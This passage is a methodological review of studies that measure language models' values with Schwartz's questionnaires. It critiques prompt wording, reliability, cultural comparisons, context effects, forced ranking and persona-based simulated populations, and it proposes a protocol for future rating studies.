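One problem is that the prompt asked what personality the chatbot's creators wanted it to have. A chatbot could give a low rating to a portrait of someone who likes to be in charge simply because companies don't describe their assistants that way. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reply that models have no values of their own to report, so the prompt had to ask them to answer as if they did. They add that a direct question about the creators' intentions has high face validity, meaning it plainly asks what the researchers want to know. This is a fair defence of using the prompt to learn how a chatbot describes its design, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with those of people who were describing themselves.

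The researchers also ran a slightly reworded version of the prompt, and the answers were consistent with those from the first. They acknowledge that they did not test whether someone could change the profiles by deliberately manipulating the prompt.

Reliability looks high, with Cronbach's alpha ranging from .74 for tradition to .97 for stimulation. But Hadar-Shoval and colleagues calculated alpha on all 40 runs together, so differences between the four chatbots could produce high alphas even if answers to the items for a value don't correlate within any one chatbot.

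They also split each chatbot's runs into two halves and compared the average rating over all 57 items. Agreement was good by the usual standards, but the expected differences between halves ranged from about −0.8 to +1.0 points on the six-point scale. A chatbot's overall tendency to agree could therefore shift by almost a point from one run to another. Centring removes this shift from the profile. Even perfect agreement between the halves would show only that a chatbot answers consistently, which it could do even if the questionnaire measured something other than values.

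The factor analysis tested whether the items for each value fit together as measures of one thing. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each of the ten broad values and set .90 as the minimum for two indices of fit. The results were as follows:

- Conformity, security, tradition and self-direction passed on both indices.
- Power passed on one index (.917) but not on the other (.845).
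- Universalism failed on both (.869 and .803).
- Achievement, hedonism and stimulation had only three items each, too few to calculate any fit.
- The analysis for benevolence did not converge, so it gave no usable result.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report acceptable fit and high factor loadings for nine of the ten values, but only four clearly met the study's own standard. They suggest that the analysis for benevolence may have failed by chance because the sample was small. In their follow-up study, which had twice as many runs, the analysis for benevolence converged and fit well. However, this time they let the errors of some items correlate where the software suggested it, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

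They analysed each value separately, which could not show how the values relate to one another. To examine that, they used correlations, which they describe as similar to Schwartz's model. The table below gives the correlation between each value and the next one around the circle. The theory predicts that these correlations will generally be positive.

| Neighbouring values | August 2023 (40 runs) | November 2023 (80 runs) |
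|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and stimulation | −.47 | −.08 |
| Stimulation and hedonism | +.78 | +.62 |
| Hedonism and achievement | +.75 | +.42 |
| Achievement and power | −.07 | +.23 |
| Power and security | +.06 | −.02 |
| Security and conformity | −.46 | −.44 |
| Conformity and tradition | +.62 | +.05 |
| Conformity and benevolence | −.55 | −.54 |
| Benevolence and universalism | +.45 | .00 |
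| Universalism and self-direction | .00 | +.32 |

In August, only four of the ten pairs had a clearly positive correlation and three had a clearly negative one. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list the negative correlation between benevolence and conformity as support for the theory, although the theory places these two values next to each other. Self-direction and conformity, which the theory places on opposite sides, had a weak positive correlation in both studies. Centring lowers correlations, but with ten values the average effect is only about −.11, too small to explain correlations such as −.47.

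This doesn't prove that chatbots organise values differently from people, because the correlations depend mostly on differences between four chatbots. The paper's significance tests count the 40 runs as 40 respondents, but with four independent respondents, a correlation has to exceed .95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation between conformity and tradition fell from .62 in August to .05 in November with the same four products, as can happen with so little independent data.

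The finding that each chatbot had a recognisable profile has better support. A discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that best separate groups, clearly distinguished the four chatbots in both studies. Each chatbot's runs were more like one another than like the other chatbots' runs. But the analysis could also separate chatbots that use the rating scale differently, so this result alone doesn't show that their values differ.

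Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also respond to the broader objection that a model can't have a stable profile because it will answer in any style a user requests. They point out that a person can guess how someone from another culture would fill in the questionnaire and still have values of their own. The comparison is reasonable, but it only answers the objection if researchers can tell which of a model's answers are its own. A prompt that asks for the personality the creators wanted is itself a request to describe a character, so researchers can't tell from the answers whether they are the model's own.

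### The dilemmas

To test whether the scores predict choices, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the chatbots two dilemmas from mental health care. One dilemma was between an option that expressed universalism and one that expressed power, and the other was between self-direction and tradition. Each chatbot answered each dilemma ten times. All 80 answers favored the universalism or self-direction option, which the researchers present as evidence that the profiles predict decisions.

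But if every answer is the same, differences in scores can't predict differences in choice. GPT-3.5 was the only chatbot that did not score above the human midpoint on self-direction, yet it chose the self-direction option as often as the others. The choices were also easy to predict without the questionnaire. People in most countries rank universalism above power and self-direction above tradition, so a typical person whose choices followed these priorities would have picked the same options. The researchers did not give the dilemmas to people, so nobody knows whether the chatbots chose differently from a human therapist. They call for further tests of predictive validity.

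Hadar-Shoval and colleagues extended the test to primary care in November 2023. They repeated the questionnaire with the same four chatbots and gave each chatbot four dilemmas, ten times each. The two dilemmas about power concerned whether to treat patients by medical need alone or also to consider things like status and personal connections.

| Dilemma | Conflict | Choices for the first value |
|---|---|---|
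| Flu vaccines | Universalism or power | 30 of 40 |
| Experimental therapy overseas | Universalism or power | 38 of 40 |
| Dialysis at the end of life | Self-direction or tradition | 40 of 40 |
| Contraception | Self-direction or tradition | 40 of 40 |

The flu vaccine dilemma is the most informative because the chatbots disagreed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 always chose universalism and Bard did so nine times out of ten, while GPT-3.5 chose power nine times out of ten. GPT-3.5 was also the only one of the four that scored above the human midpoint on power. We would expect this pattern if values were linked to choices, but it comes from one chatbot in one dilemma. In the dilemma about overseas therapy, GPT-3.5 chose universalism at least eight times out of ten.

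GPT-3.5 also scored above the human midpoint on tradition and below it on self-direction, yet it chose self-direction over tradition every time. These results may be consistent. People on average rate self-direction so far above tradition that GPT-3.5 could rate tradition higher than they do, and self-direction lower, and still rate self-direction above tradition. A choice between two values should depend on which ranks higher in the chatbot's own profile. Its distance from the human midpoint would matter only for predicting that it chooses tradition more often than people do, and testing that requires human answers.

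The chatbots also rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they recommended each option. The more strongly they recommended one, the less they recommended the other. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues think this fits the idea that embedded values raise confidence in the chosen answer, but almost any reason to prefer one option, including a rule in a medical textbook, would produce the same pattern.

### Culture as an explanation

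Hadar-Shoval and colleagues describe the chatbots' profiles as Western because they favour universalism and self-direction over power and tradition. In their earlier study, they warned that a chatbot with such priorities might encourage a patient's independence without considering family and community. That concern is plausible for self-direction and tradition, which cultures emphasise to different degrees. But a low score for power is poor evidence of a Western outlook, because power comes last in the order that most countries share and also came last in Wang and colleagues' Chinese sample.

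The comparison with the human midpoint can't show which culture a chatbot resembles either, because the midpoint combines groups from many countries. To show that a chatbot is closer to the Western groups, researchers would have to compare its whole profile with each of the 49 groups separately.

To study culture, Segerer (2025) compared models from different countries in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*. He gave the 40-item PVQ to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Unlike Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, he used the normal instruction, which asks how much each person "is or is not like you". He predicted that DeepSeek, because it came from a more collectivist culture, would rate self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement lower than the other two models would.

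He analysed the answers with an ordinal regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher rating change with the model and the kind of value. The regression uses openness to change as the baseline for the other regions of the circle, and it separates any overall tendency of DeepSeek to rate higher or lower from differences on particular values.

| Effect on the odds of a higher rating | Estimate (log odds) | 95% interval |
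|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, compared with openness | +1.27 | 0.67 to 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement, compared with openness | −0.49 | −1.13 to 0.12 |
| Conservation, compared with openness | 0.00 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| ChatGPT's general level, compared with Gemini's | +0.48 | 0.06 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek's general level, compared with Gemini's | −0.38 | −0.92 to 0.19 |
| Extra effect for DeepSeek on self-transcendence | +0.35 | −0.71 to 1.40 |
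| Extra effect for DeepSeek on self-enhancement | −2.08 | −5.28 to −0.10 |

Most clearly, the models favoured self-transcendence. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for these items as for openness items. DeepSeek did not favour self-transcendence more than the other models did, contrary to Segerer's first prediction. It did rate self-enhancement lower, as he predicted, but the estimate is very imprecise. The interval for the reduction in the odds runs from about 9% to more than 99%. Segerer does not state how many times each model answered. If each answered only once, DeepSeek's result for self-enhancement would rest on seven ratings.

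The regression also assumes that ChatGPT and Gemini have the same priorities and differ only in how high they rate everything, so it couldn't detect a difference in values between the two American models. Without that baseline, it is hard to judge whether DeepSeek differs from them more than is normal for models from different companies. Segerer used no human data for comparison, so his results don't show whether any of the models resembled people in China or the West.

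DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its ratings were low partly because of how it interpreted the questions, which has little to do with Chinese culture. When the questionnaire described someone who wanted to impress others, DeepSeek replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress, but it interpreted the question differently. It reasoned that its developers and users judge how well it performs, and chose "a little like me".

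Segerer writes that DeepSeek's ratings may reflect a design choice about how an AI should respond to such statements, and that researchers would have to vary training data and later training separately to find out. His conclusion that the models encode "culturally situated biases" is too strong, because comparing one Chinese model with two American ones can't separate culture from the other differences between the companies.

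### How far the profiles apply to newer models

Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. They also found that the models generally emphasized universalism and other prosocial values but differed on benevolence, self-direction and following rules. The chatbots that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested two years earlier had differed on similar points. All these profiles describe products from 2022 to early 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

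Work from 2026 mainly uses the questionnaires to study models that have been given personas. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince, 2026) uses the PVQ-RR to measure how one model's answers change when the prompt assigns it a persona built around one of the ten values. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gives the 40-item form to models that simulate whole populations. The scores in such studies depend on the personas as well as the model, so they aren't direct updates to the profiles from 2023.

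The high rating for universalism and benevolence is the result most likely to hold for newer models, because it has recurred in models from several companies and with different questionnaires and prompts. But people also rate these values highly. The evidence that models put universalism further above their other values than people do comes mainly from two studies by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, which tested the same four chatbots.

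The finer details of a profile may change within a few months. GPT-3.5 scored below the human midpoint on power in August 2023 and above it in November, although Hadar-Shoval and colleagues give the same version date, August 3, for OpenAI's models in both studies. The change could come from an unannounced update, a difference in the prompt or ordinary variation between sessions. A score from 2023 is therefore not a reliable guide to the same company's current model, which researchers need to test directly.

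## How wording, context and forced ranking change the result

Researchers who give a model the PVQ must decide whom the questions address, how to label the answers, whether to ask one item at a time, and what text comes before the first question. Each choice can change the model's value profile, in some cases by as much as human groups differ.

### Who is asked, and in what words

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked chatbots what personality their creators wanted, while Segerer asked how much each portrait was "like you". Comparing their results can't show how the difference in wording affected the answers, because the studies also used different models and different forms of the questionnaire. A clean test would ask the same model both questions.

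The nearest comparison is in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), where models read a situation and stated their position on each of Schwartz's ten values. One prompt treated the model as a generic assistant, and another told it to imagine itself in the situation. This change had a limited effect, and the value definitions in the prompt mattered more. Addressing the model as an assistant or as a participant may therefore make little difference, but neither prompt asked about the creators' wishes.

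In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how prompt wording affects scores on the PVQ itself. They had five language models each revise a prompt for the 40-item form, then gave all five versions to ten models from American and Chinese companies. The standard deviation of a value's score between versions averaged 9.3% of its mean, or about 0.37 points for a value with a mean rating of 4. By comparison, the middle half of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups spans 0.33 points on benevolence–caring. Centring would remove any part of the variation that affects all values equally.

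The versions differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which words mattered. One version asks about the model's "personality" or "inclinations". Another asks about the principles that guide its responses and also changes the answer scale, so that a 3 means "somewhat aligned with my approach" instead of "a little like me". Two versions mention Schwartz by name, which could lead a model to draw on texts about his theory.

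### Answer labels and item order

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested five versions of a prompt for opinion questions on three instruction-tuned models. Labeling the answer options with letters instead of numbers, or reversing their order, had a larger effect than changing how the prompt framed the question.

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested the effect of reversing the answer numbering on a depression questionnaire with 21 questions and four answers to each, collecting 5,250 completed questionnaires per model. Higher numbers usually mean more severe symptoms, but in the reversed version they mean milder ones. Reversal lowered the depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama enough to change their severity level, but slightly raised Qwen's. Since the direction of the error depends on the model, researchers can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

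A simple remedy is to ask every question twice, with the answer labels reversed the second time, and average the two scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does this with a moral questionnaire. If a model always prints 6, it scores 6 on every value with the usual labels and 1 with the reversed labels. The average is 3.5 for every value, so the profile is flat, as it should be for a model that ignores the questions. This check would have shown whether GPT-3 gave both benevolence and power the maximum score in 2022 only because it favoured one number.

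The average can also hide how much a model's answers change with the direction of the scale, so readers need to see the gap as well as the average. If a model scores 6 in one direction and 2 in the other, an average of 4 describes neither set of answers. The Norwegian study claims only that its average doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, not that it is closer to the truth than either run.

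That study also varied whether the model received one item per prompt or the whole questionnaire. When a model answers all the items together, its earlier answers become part of its input, so the order of the items can matter. *CAPE* (2025) tested this on a Big Five personality questionnaire with three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave stable profiles, as people do, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results don't show which current models are sensitive to item order.

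### Temperature and language

A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rank the same moral statements ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. GPT-5.1's repeated rankings correlated at only .47 on average at temperature 0 and .48 at 0.7, while two small Qwen models gave identical rankings every time at both settings. In this experiment, consistency depended far more on the model than on the temperature.

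Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of temperature when they ran four models at 0, 0.5 and 1.0, but they had the models choose between courses of action instead of answering the PVQ. On the PVQ, GPT-3's score for power fell by more than a point as the temperature rose.

The language of the PVQ had little effect on the models' value profiles in their study. All ten models answered in English and in a validated Chinese translation, and the correlations between each model's two profiles ranged from .954 to .991. This makes it unlikely that the models' profiles looked alike only because the test was in English. But correlations ignore differences in the ratings' overall level or spread, and two languages can't represent all the others, particularly those with much less training text.

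### The conversation before the questionnaire

People's answers about their values shouldn't depend much on whether they have just played chess or corrected some grammar. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested whether this was also true of ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. They varied the context in three ways:

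- a short conversation about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke;
- the format of the question, such as a chat message, a configuration file or computer code;
- a Wikipedia paragraph about one of six kinds of music.

They asked each question separately and repeated the questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options. Conversation topics and text formats significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs significantly changed those for every value except power. For example, benevolence, universalism and self-direction scored lower and power scored higher when the questions appeared in C++ code than when they appeared in a chat.

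Kovač and colleagues measured each change with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The change in the value power between the chat and C++ contexts had a d of 5.86. In the human studies they used for comparison, the largest d was 0.53, found both for young adults' conformity over eight years and for benevolence after people read a text that encouraged it.

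This comparison exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and people. The human standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, whereas ChatGPT's measures how much its scores vary when the answer options are reordered. If ChatGPT's standard deviation is 0.1 points, a shift of 0.5 points gives a d of 5, but the same shift in people with a standard deviation of 1 point gives a d of 0.5. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between answer orders and people is imperfect. Their results show that context reliably changed ChatGPT's scores, but not that it changed them ten times as much as people's scores change over eight years of adult life.

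Some of the contexts may also be less neutral than they look. Tradition scores were much higher, and stimulation scores lower, after the paragraph on gospel than after the one on heavy metal. Gospel is religious music and tradition includes religious custom, so the difference may reflect an association that many people would recognise.

Context can shift mean scores. When a model plays many people, context can also change how those people rank against each other. The benevolence scores below are invented.

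| Simulated person | After topic A | After topic B | After topic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank correlation with topic A | | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Topic B lowers everyone's benevolence score by a point, so the mean falls but Ada still ranks first. Topic C leaves the mean unchanged but puts Ada last. A researcher who compares one model with human averages should worry about shifts in the mean, while one who simulates a population should worry about changes in ranking, because the simulated people no longer differ from one another in the same way.

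Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, measured this second kind of change in 21 models from six families. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and 50 real people, held a short conversation on one of five topics, and answered the 40-item PVQ. The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had an average rank-order correlation between topics of .43 for the fictional characters and .50 for the real people. In human studies, the correlation was .57 for children from age 10 to 12 and .66 for adults from age 20 to 28. The comparison favours the models, because people's values had years to change between measurements, while only the conversation differed for the models.

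Each respondent's order of values was more stable. Without a persona, Mixtral's value hierarchies after different topics correlated at .84, and several other models were in or near the human range of .59 to .66.

The difference between the two measures grew in longer conversations. For Mixtral playing fictional characters, the rank-order correlation fell from .42 after three messages to about .16 after 43, while each character's own ranking of values stayed as stable as before. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters drifted towards a similar value profile. A researcher who checked only whether each character's priorities were consistent would have missed this drift.

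They also checked whether characters who scored high on benevolence gave more coins to a beggar. In the most stable models, higher scorers tended to give more, but no correlation reached .3. All 21 models date from early 2024 or before, so these figures are out of date. The method still applies to newer models, and it shows that a single questionnaire given at the start of a conversation can't establish how a persona will answer later.

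### Why ratings let a respondent call everything important

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to endorse a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. Meyer and colleagues found that, on personality tests, response habits explain a much larger share of the differences between models than of those between people. The PVQ has no reversed items to expose these habits.

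Socially desirable answering is a different problem, in which the respondent favours whatever sounds good. Such a model could rate helpfulness 6 and domination 1, and centring would not remove the difference. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known Big Five profiles. All nine showed strong socially desirable answering on ordinary rating scales. The researchers then built a test from 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching the two statements in each pair for how desirable they sounded. This greatly reduced the bias, and the scores still largely recovered the intended profiles. The study tested personality, so a values test built this way might not work equally well.

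Even an honest respondent can rate every portrait 6, and centring can't recover any priorities from such answers. Forced ranking prevents this, because a statement can move up only if another moves down. It also removes most of the effect of a general tendency to agree.

Forced ranking, like best-worst scaling, shows only how important values are relative to each other. It also does not stop a respondent from ranking the most respectable statements first, unless the researchers match the options for desirability, as Okada and colleagues did.

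### Sorting 140 moral statements

Zheng and colleagues applied forced ranking to people and models with a Q-sort, a method in which respondents sort statements into columns with a fixed number of places. They wrote 140 moral statements in English and assigned each to one of Schwartz's nineteen values. The task was to decide how much each statement was worth prioritising as a general moral principle, which is a different question from how much a portrait is like oneself. The nine columns ran from −4 to +4:

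| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Respondents therefore had to put 56 statements in the negative columns, although most of the 140 are principles that many people would accept. The instructions described −4 as "extremely unacceptable", but respondents may have put a statement there only because it seemed less urgent than the rest. The largest group of people gave −4 to the statement that very different pay for the same work is unjust, but this does not show that they approved of unequal pay.

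**The human viewpoints.** Thirty-five people completed the sort. Factor analysis grouped people who sorted the statements similarly and produced a typical sort for each group. Zheng and colleagues named the three viewpoints Empathic Protection, defined by 22 people, Civic Decency, defined by eight, and Liberty & Accountability, defined by five. The names don't always fit. The highest-ranked statements in Liberty & Accountability are mostly about helping and caring for others, and its lowest column includes the statement that governments should not tightly control information.

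Thirty-five people can be enough for a Q-sort, because its purpose is to find shared viewpoints, not to estimate how common they are. The researchers left out one person at a time and recalculated the three viewpoints. On average, the new versions correlated with the originals at .997, .981 and .950. So no single person created the viewpoints, although the correlation for the third, which rests on five people, fell to .751 in one case. This check can't show that new participants would produce the same three. The participants came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks and 31 were under 35 years old, so their sorts can't represent humanity or rule out other common viewpoints.

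Twelve models each sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts. Stability in the table is the average correlation between a model's repeated sorts. Similarity measures how closely a map of the statements based on the model's sorts matches a map based on the three human viewpoints, after Procrustes alignment. It would be 1 if the maps matched exactly.

| Model | Stability, temperature 0 | Stability, 0.7 | Similarity, temperature 0 | Similarity, 0.7 |
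|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .599 | .773 | .371 | .234 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .863 | .863 | .139 | .198 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .794 | .820 | .174 | .123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .759 | .759 | .047 | .048 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .997 | .982 | .065 | .042 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | .934 | undefined | .124 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .546 | .608 | .277 | .341 |
| GPT-5.1 | .473 | .478 | .372 | .366 |
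| GPT-5.2 | .728 | .751 | .186 | .156 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen3-Max | .803 | .865 | .237 | .144 |

No model's map closely matched the human map, and newer models' maps weren't consistently closer than older ones'. Scores on a second measure, which compares the distances between statements on the two maps, were even lower, at most .176.

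The undefined results follow from how Zheng and colleagues built the models' maps. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a model's ten sorts differ, and they needed three of these to match the three human viewpoints. Ten identical sorts contain no differences, so they can't produce a map. Identical sorts don't mean that Qwen3-8B has no priorities, or that its priorities are unlike people's. The model could also have printed the statements in the order it received them. Such a list would pass the study's automatic checks, which look for missing, repeated and invalid statements.

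The same method makes the other similarity scores hard to interpret. The human map comes from differences between people's viewpoints, but a model's map comes from differences between its repeated answers to one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sorts were almost identical, so its map rests on very small differences. A low score may mean only that a model's variation between runs doesn't resemble disagreement between people.

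Zheng and colleagues made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average sort with each human viewpoint and kept the best match. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median of these best correlations was .143 and the highest was .332. In Huang and colleagues' study, average PVQ scores from models and people correlated at .91. Both results can be true, because models can agree with people that benevolence matters more than power yet order dozens of respectable moral statements quite differently.

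Forced ranking didn't remove the effect of wording either. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at .099 at temperature 0 and .302 at temperature 0.7. Part of the disagreement is variation between runs, since they used three runs per wording, but the ranking is still too unstable to support fine distinctions between values.

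A single model's agreement with people also varied across regions of the value circle, and was weak or negative in some. But the statements cover the circle unevenly. Forty-two are about universalism–concern, while none are about stimulation, humility or power–resources. When the study compared single values, it left out those with fewer than eight statements, so only six of the nineteen remained. None of the six belongs to openness to change or self-enhancement, so this test would hardly detect a model's very unusual views on pleasure, ambition or power.

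People and models saw the same statements but did different tasks. People sorted the statements into columns on a screen, without having to order them within a column, and could not submit until every column had the right number. This took a median of 44 minutes. The models had to print 140 identifiers in strict order without repeating or omitting any, and a program then divided the list into columns. Zheng and colleagues got similar results using the full rankings instead of the columns, so the division had little effect on the results. The tasks still aren't equivalent, because printing a long list also tests whether a model can keep track of what it has already printed. A fairer comparison would have people and models choose repeatedly from the same small sets of statements.

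### A protocol for rating studies

These findings suggest the following procedure for a study that compares a model's PVQ ratings with people's:

1. Ask the model about itself in the questionnaire's own words, and run any question about its creators' wishes as a separate test. This prevents a description of a product from passing as a self-rating.
2. Use several paraphrases that don't mention Schwartz or the name of the test, and report how much the scores vary between them. Otherwise, a quirk of one wording can look like a value.
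3. Give the answer options in both directions and ask for the words instead of a number, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* does. This exposes a preference for a position on the list and avoids a preference for a particular digit.
4. Ask each item in a fresh conversation, then repeat the test with all items together in shuffled orders. The comparison shows whether earlier answers affect later ones.
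5. Repeat the questionnaire after several unrelated conversations, including long ones, and in every language the conclusions will cover. This prevents researchers from mistaking a profile that appears in one context for a general one.
6. Record the model version and temperature, and use repeated runs only to estimate the variation in that model's answers. Counting them as separate people would make the evidence look stronger than it is.
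7. Centre the scores within each run before averaging across runs. This stops a general tendency to give high ratings from looking like strong values. *GYROval* (2026), which compares value tests, describes a similar procedure in *Value Portrait* (2025), which combines three wordings with two option orders and centres the scores.
8. Add a forced-choice test with equally desirable options, and show each pair in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does, to cancel position effects. This tests whether the priorities remain when the model can't call everything important or simply choose what sounds best.

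## Asking models to answer as many different people

Researchers can find the value circle only among respondents who differ, and one model's answers often vary too little across repeated runs. So they ask the model to answer as a different person each time, then look for the circle in this simulated population.

### Five prompts

Rozen and colleagues compared five prompts in the 2025 version of their study, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Each model received all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR at once and had to reply with numbers only. The researchers ran every prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7, and counted each completed questionnaire as one simulated person.

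| Prompt | What it added to the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Value anchor | An instruction to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws" |
| Demographic | A random age from 18 to 75, a gender, an occupation and a hobby |
| Generated persona | A description of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier |
| Name | A title and a surname, with 60 combinations from each of five ethnic groups |

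The anchor phrases come from a best-worst survey of the refined values, so they don't repeat the portraits word for word, but they are close in meaning. For example, the phrase for universalism–nature is about protecting the environment, and one of the portraits for that value describes someone who finds it important to care for nature. A high score for the anchored value therefore shows only that the model followed the instruction, so the scores for the other eighteen values are more informative.

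### The order of the values

The models' value hierarchies, averaged over the simulated people, were mostly close to the human one. Many of the rank correlations exceeded 0.8, and those for the value anchor ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Rozen and colleagues also compared the human norms with representative samples from the European Social Survey and found a correlation of 0.79, apparently over ten values instead of nineteen. By this rough comparison, the anchored models were about as close to the norms as those samples were.

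GPT-4 with the plain prompt was the clear exception, with a very low correlation. It ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring eighteenth, while people ranked them sixteenth and first. GPT-4's ranking was much closer to the human one when the prompt described a person.

The centred scores for the value anchor at temperature 0 show where the models still differed from people:

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
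|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Security–personal | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.87 | 0.23 |
| Face | 0.05 | −0.28 | −1.01 | −0.24 |
| Universalism–nature | −0.10 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.98 | −1.57 | −0.68 |
| Power–dominance | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.14 | −1.86 |

All three models rated power–dominance much lower than people did, and two rated care for nature more than a point higher. This is partly because of the anchors. The list has twenty phrases, one for each of the nineteen values and one for animal welfare. Six express concern for other people, nature or animals and only two are about power, so the simulated population leaned towards self-transcendence before any model answered. The models may also have their own tendency to rate power low, but an average over all the anchors can't show whether the ratings stay low when the anchor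 is power.

### How closely the simulated people formed the circle

Rozen and colleagues also measured the misfit between each model's map of the values and the human one, which is zero when the two are identical. Procrustes alignment usually scales both maps to the same size. If they were scaled that way here, two random arrangements of nineteen points would have a misfit of about 0.92 on average. The table gives the misfit at temperature 0.

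| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.16 | no result | 0.31 | 0.23 |

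With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map was no closer to the human one than a random arrangement, and Gemini's was little better. With the value anchor, every model's map came much closer. The results at temperature 0.7 were similar, so the description of the person mattered far more than randomness in the choice of words. When the researchers presented the portraits one at a time to the two Llama models, the value anchor again gave the best fit.

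Anchors were not clearly better for every model, though. At temperature 0.7, Gemma 2 9B had a misfit of 0.12 with only names, against 0.11 with anchors. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic descriptions (0.15) than with anchors (0.17), and GPT-4 did equally well with generated personas and with anchors (0.22). In these cases, the answers had a fairly human structure even though the researchers had not chosen people for their values.

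### Why anchoring produces a circle

To look for the mechanism, Rozen and colleagues arranged the nineteen values in their order around the circle, aligned all the anchored profiles so that the anchored value was at position zero, and averaged them. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and the scores fell towards the opposite side of the circle before rising again. In the preprint, they report that a sine function fitted this wave well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

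A wave of this kind is enough to create the circle. Give each value i a position on the circle as an angle θᵢ, and suppose that anchoring a model on value a gives value i the score

score(i, a) = cos(θᵢ − θₐ)

If the anchors lie evenly around the circle, each value's scores average zero and have a variance of ½. The product of the scores for values i and j averages ½ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Dividing this by the variance gives their correlation:

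r(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

With nineteen values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and would correlate at .95. Values a quarter of the circle apart would correlate at zero, and values on opposite sides at almost −1. These figures are idealised, but they follow the pattern Schwartz's theory predicts.

The derivation shows that the circle depends on both the researchers' design and the model's answers. The researchers chose to simulate people whose values differed in ways that covered the whole circle. If they had used only two opposite anchors, such as benevolence and power, nearly every correlation would have been +1 or −1 and the map would have been a line. The wave came from the model, and if the model had raised only the anchored value, every pair of values would have correlated at about −.06 and no circle would have appeared.

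Gemma 2 9B doesn't fit this account neatly. Its average profile was the only one without a clear wave, yet its anchored map was among the closest to the human one. Averaging over nineteen anchors may hide a response that is strong for some anchors and weak for others, so the wave may not be the full explanation in every model.

The 300 runs also provide far less independent data than 300 people would, because the effective sample is the list of twenty anchor phrases. If the researchers divided the runs evenly, each phrase had fifteen, and at temperature 0 those would be nearly identical.

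### Knowing which values go together

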